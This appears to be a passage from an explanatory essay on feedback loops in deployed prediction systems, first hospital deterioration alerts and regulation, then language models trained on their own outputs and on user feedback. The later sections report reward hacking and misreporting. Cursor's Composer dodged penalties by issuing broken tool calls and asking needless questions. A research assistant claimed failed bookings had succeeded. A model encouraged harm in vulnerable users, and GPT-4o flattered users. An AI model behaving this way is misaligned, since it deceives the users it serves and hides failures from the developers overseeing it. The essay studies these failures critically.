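Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recognise that their method depends on the model not affecting the care of held-out patients. They suggest assigning each clinician only to patients with scores or only to patients without them, where this is ethical. This prevents contamination only if clinicians who used the model in an earlier period are not still influenced by it in the next. They also suggest giving held-out patients a score based on expert opinion, without telling clinicians which kind of score they are seeing.

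They consider contamination less serious if the new habits last, because the habits then become part of ordinary care, which an updated model should account for. This is reasonable for a score that estimates risk under ordinary care, but it does not help a hospital that wants to know the untreated risk, or one whose experienced staff are about to leave.

Keeping the two groups on separate wards reduces contamination, but the wards may differ in other ways. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four hospital units. The system sent clinicians alerts about deterioration for one group, and generated alerts without sending them for the other. Such silent alerts let researchers identify the same kind of high-risk patient in both groups. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the groups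 could explain part of any result.

### A randomised trial and a before-and-after study

A trial that randomises whole hospital units can deal with both problems if it includes enough units. In 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues reported such a trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating from patterns in nurses' records, such as how often they check on the patient. For a year, 37 units in two American health systems used it and 37 others provided their usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays.

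At any given time, patients on the units with CONCERN had a 36% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval: 22% to 47%). Their hospital stays were also shorter, but they had a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The system may have saved lives partly by prompting staff to move patients there sooner.

These results show that intensive care transfers can be a misleading measure of deterioration. By that measure, patients did worse with CONCERN, and its warnings could look accurate partly because staff acted on them. But fewer patients died than in the randomly chosen comparison group, which shows that patients benefited. Doctors who work on both kinds of unit could still contaminate the comparison, which would usually make the benefit look smaller.

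A 2026 study of automatic rapid-response alerts had no comparison group of this kind. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, describes how 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into their electronic records. When a patient's score passed 60, the system alerted the rapid response team directly on their mobile devices. The study covered 23,132 patients. Among those with scores above 60, the in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% before the direct alerts began to 18.6% afterwards.

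Going by the raw figures, the odds of death fell by 24%. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk, the reduction was 18%. Recorded differences between the two periods therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent improvement, and unrecorded ones may account for more.

Different patients may also have scored above 60 after the change. Suppose 1,000 patients originally scored above 60 and 231 of them died. If staff then measured vital signs more often, they might catch brief abnormalities that pushed another 330 patients above 60. If 5% of these less severely ill patients died, the death rate for the whole group would fall from 23.1% to 18.6% without the alert saving anyone. Adjusting for risk would correct this only if the records captured how ill the patients were.

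Even if the whole improvement was real, the notifications may not have caused it. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers attribute the benefit to a likely combination of staff education, greater clinical awareness, alerts in the records and automatic notifications. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) reports that rapid response teams were also called out more often after the change. This is consistent with the notifications having changed care, but it does not show how many deaths they prevented.

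Randomised evidence of this kind is rare. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 articles on 56 models in clinical use. It labels the impact studies as before-and-after, prospective, retrospective or pilot, and none as a randomised trial. Developers had updated only 13% of the models after putting them into use.

### Rules in the European Union and the United States

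The European Union's AI Act regulates feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

Article 15 does not require a holdout set or any other data free of the system's influence. A developer could try to comply through causal corrections, restrictions on retraining or randomisation. The rule's scope is also unclear. An alert that retrains itself every night clearly continues to learn, but a hospital could argue that a fixed model it replaces once a year does not, even though the replacement learns from the same distorted outcomes.

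*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I. Medical devices belong to the second group, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

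Developers also have little official detail on what compliance involves. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management, and the others were still in development.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices obtain approval for future changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

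The guidance cannot oblige manufacturers to collect unexposed data because FDA guidance is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. A manufacturer could still include a holdout set in its plan's method for testing updates. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned in 2023 that biases from naive updating might go undetected if developers could update models without seeking approval each time. A plan that tests each new model only on recent deployment data would carry that risk, because the old model would have influenced both the training and test data.

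## Language models that learn from the effects of their own actions

The ward alert could change its data only through the staff who acted on it, but a language model can act directly. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and in doing so it answers questions, edits programs and books flights. Its developer may then train it on how users respond. Because the model's output is both an action and part of the data, it can cause errors even before any retraining.

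### Treating one's own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The prize is equally likely to be in either box. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there:

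**P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1**

Now the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by picking each box half the time. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, even though half the time that box will contain a frog.

The location of the prize is a confounder. In the recordings it influenced both the choice and the result, but it cannot influence a choice made in ignorance. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, using the do-operator. The model picks box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize is, so:

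**P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½**

The model can learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having chosen it.

The error can also outweigh evidence against it. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose machine 3 has a 20% chance of being the best, and the model plays it and wins nothing.

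| How the model treats its choice | Weight if machine 3 is best | Weight for each other machine | Chance that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence, like the expert's | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 33% |
| As an intervention | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8% |

Losing should make machine 3 look worse, but if the model treats its choice as evidence, the loss makes the machine look better, and the model will probably play it again. In one simulated run, a model with this fault played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Models that treated their choices as interventions tried several machines and then mostly settled on the best one.

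A language model can make the same mistake with facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the model's training text, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so once the model has written "Maxwell", it treats that name as more likely to be correct and builds on the guess in later sentences.

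Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when the rest of the text supplies the missing information, for example if the user has pasted in the paper's title page. The error can be large when the text is ambiguous and the model cannot find out more. They also warn that if developers add the model's text to its training data, retraining will reinforce its mistakes.

One proposed form of training avoids the error. The model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what the right action would have been. Training penalises the model for having given that action a low probability. The expert must be present throughout, because recordings are not enough. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

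### Retraining on the results of its own attempts

A model can also correct the error without an expert if it learns from the results of its own attempts. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five change at random. The experts in the training data knew the full code, so they never had to flip a switch twice. A model trained on their games therefore predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses.

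The researchers recorded the model's games, labelled its failures as failures and retrained it. The gap between its predicted and true chances of success, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, from 16% to 17%, because retraining could not supply the five random settings.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, in which a model underestimates how well it will play later. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of winners start with a heart. A model told to play like a winner therefore usually starts with a heart, although it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it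 would then play two more. As the model repeatedly retrains on its own wins, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) that imitation learning methods that let the learner practise recover better from early mistakes than methods that use only the expert's recordings. The latter treat the learner's mistakes as if the expert had made them. In several control tasks, learners trained only on recordings did worse when they could see their past actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends this work to experts who know only part of the hidden context.

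The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also changes how it handles its own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that assistants' predictions were much less uncertain when continuing their own text than when continuing other text. A base model, which has not had this training, barely distinguished its own replies from those of other models. But an assistant could recognise its own text without discounting the guesses in it, and greater certainty could even make it more likely to repeat them.

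Retraining worked in these games because a padlock opens only with the right code, regardless of what the model writes. Users' reactions are less reliable feedback because a model's words can change them.

### Live training of a coding model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Each cycle takes about five hours.

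1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. It checks the new version on test suites, including the company's own CursorBench.
4. If performance has not dropped significantly, it releases the new version to users.

Cursor can simulate the computer Composer works on much more easily than it can simulate the person directing it, so live use provides real user behavior that simulated training lacks. Because the training cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version being trained. This avoids most of the reweighting that data from another version would need, but Composer still influences the data it learns from.

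Cursor evaluated the result with A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Replies came 10.3% faster, which may itself have left fewer users dissatisfied. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error and does not specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

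**Invalid tool calls.** Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a penalty for them.

Suppose users make 600 easy requests, of which Composer can complete 90%, and 400 hard ones, of which it can complete 20%.

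| What happens with hard requests | Requests completed | Examples kept | Recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer attempts them | 620 | 1,000 | 62% |
| Composer issues broken calls, and Cursor discards them | 540 | 600 | 90% |
| Composer issues broken calls, and Cursor counts them as failures | 540 | 1,000 | 54% |

Recorded success rises from 62% to 90% while users get 80 fewer working results. As with selective labels, the model's actions determine which outcomes enter the data. But Composer's training encouraged it to keep failures out of the data, whereas a lender's model isn't rewarded when a refused applicant's outcome is missing.

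If a success scores +1 and a failure −1, attempts at a hard request that succeed 20% of the time score −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. A broken call that is discarded gets no score, but it becomes more likely as attempts become less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, Composer was never penalized for asking too many, and editing rates fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

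When Composer asks a question instead of making an edit, nobody learns whether the edit would have worked, so in this case Cursor had no discarded failures to restore. It had to decide how much to value a question. Cursor could estimate this by making Composer edit immediately on a random sample of risky requests and comparing the final results with those from similar requests where it could ask first, though some users would then get worse code.

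This habit could also improve one of Cursor's measures of success. If Composer asked questions instead of attempting the 400 hard requests, 90% of its edits would succeed, up from 62%. We cannot interpret a rise in edits that persist without also knowing how many edits Composer made, which Cursor's A/B results do not include.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

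The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report the effect of removing only the ratings.

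The update did well in offline tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

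An A/B test can correctly show that users prefer a new version without revealing that it is worse for them. Randomisation removes confounding between the two groups, but it does not make a thumbs-up a good measure of quality. In this case, the test relied partly on the same kind of rating that training had rewarded. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have appeared as an improvement in the test results.

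OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as sycophancy and deception, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

### Thanks for a failed task

Most users never rate an answer, so developers also look for signs of approval such as copying or sharing. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that a user who copies an answer both liked it and chose to act. Suppose users like 80% of a model's code and 80% of its explanations, but copy half of the code they like and only 5% of the explanations they like. The copying rates will be 40% and 4%, and a model trained on them would learn to favour code. Dividing each rate by the chance that a user copies an answer they like would correct this, but the developer would have to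 know that chance for each kind of answer.

Even a user who always reacts may not know whether the task succeeded. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one test, the tool an assistant was using to book a ticket failed, and the user could not see the error. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted the failure, and it learned in training to claim that the booking had succeeded.

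The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Like Composer when it asked clarifying questions, the assistant avoided a bad rating by not doing the task.

In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while behaving well with the rest. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Because all the users were simulated, we can't infer from the experiment how many real users would reward such behaviour, but it does show that a model can have good average ratings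 while seriously harming a few people.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when such errors build up over many rounds. Small language models worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In the two-week shopping experiments, models strongly tended to end up worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs). One judge counted polite resignation as approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed.

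For two weeks, a more careful judge kept four of five models performing close to models trained on true outcomes. But it accepted few attempts, and by day 60 its models were no better than models that had judged their own work. In a customer-service test, this judge interpreted customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the assistant. Interpreting their reactions better would not have helped, because customers could not see whether the assistant had completed the task.

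### Learners that gain by changing their users

A model can also increase its reward by changing the people who provide that reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning its users' tastes. It can also make its users more predictable by driving away those with unusual tastes or changing the tastes of those who stay.

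Krueger and colleagues ask when training will lead a learner to exploit its influence on its own data. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero in the next round.

If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number raises its error to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25. Ordinary training doesn't produce this strategy because it reduces the error in the current round, and the benefit comes only in the next.

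Population-based training trains several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. If one learner happens to predict more than 0.5, its later errors are smaller and the method copies it. The researchers found that many learners trained this way exploited this effect, although the definition of error had not changed. In a simulated news service, the method also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in readers' interests. The researchers had built the recommender's influence on readers into the simulation, so the result is evidence about the training method, not about how easily real readers' interests change.

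They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so a learner that changed one copy would not be there to benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Companies can create a similar incentive when they choose between versions of a chatbot manually. If they try several for a week and keep the one with the most active users, they may select one that has made its users more dependent. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction carries the same risk. It should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot for making lasting changes in what satisfies them.

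*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, partly from live conversations. Meta compared newly released versions with the existing model in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the eight versions tested increased engagement, and depth of engagement rose by up to 19.4%. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences because signals from users were too noisy. The tests could not show whether people talked to the characters more because the conversations were better or because they found it harder to stop.

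### When a better model gets harder requests

Users also adapt to a model by changing what they ask it to do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a better model look worse. Two groups of 100 users ask for help with a routine email. Ten users in each group get an unusable reply and give up. Those who get a usable but generic reply make another routine request, while those who get an excellent reply try something difficult.

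| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Requests in the second round | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 10 routine, 80 difficult |
| Success in the second round | 83% | 72% |
| Average success over both rounds | 87% | 81% |

The newer model is at least as good as the older one at both kinds of request, and on an equal mix of the two it would succeed 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the older model. But it more often writes excellent replies to routine requests, which encourages users to try harder ones, so the older model would have the higher overall success rate in an A/B test.

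The same mechanism can reward a model for steering users towards easy requests. It can also hide a real improvement if users learned from an earlier model not to attempt hard tasks. Li proves that the two kinds of test will agree if the difference between the models on the same requests is large enough compared with the effect of the change in requests. Li recommends that companies report the mix of requests each model receives and its success on each type.

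### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor argues that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating in live training than in a simulation. A model that exploits a flaw in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working code and complain when they don't get it. Their complaints serve as bug reports on each attempt to exploit the reward.

There is some evidence that real use can expose a model's faults. Users can run Composer's code and delete it if it fails, so they can judge it without relying on what Composer tells them. Public use also exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. At Meta, live testing revealed a fault in the twelfth version of the chatbot. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's more than 70% of the time, yet engagement fell. The team now treats a figure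 above 65% as a warning that a chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model.

But Cursor's examples fit the argument poorly. Users' objections did not stop Composer from learning either habit, because the reward did not reflect the failures. The company discovered the drop in edits by monitoring Composer's behaviour, which it could also have done in a simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how, during simulated training, the team noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and relying only on the terminal, and adjusted the rewards as needed.

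Cursor also assumes that the reward captures what users want, so that a higher reward means a better model. But users' reactions can improve for other reasons. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are demanding and object to half of Composer's answers, while the other 900 object to one in ten. The overall rate of objections is 14%. If 12 of the demanding users stop using Composer, the rate among the remaining users falls to 13.6%, even though Composer has not improved. That is a relative drop of about 3%, as large as the improvement Cursor reported if its figure is also relative. An A/B test can avoid this mistake by continuing to count people who leave.

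The case for learning from live users is therefore strongest when users can check the result themselves and the developer tracks which tasks and users drop out. It is weaker for emotional support, where the conversation can change what the user wants, and for work that users cannot see, such as the failed bookings.

Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work for hours without supervision, and they think feedback will become clearer because users will judge finished work instead of single edits. But coding may then become more like the bookings, because users who have not followed the work may rely more on Composer's summary of it. Cursor could test for this by having reviewers check a random sample of finished tasks without seeing the summary, then comparing their verdicts with users' reactions.
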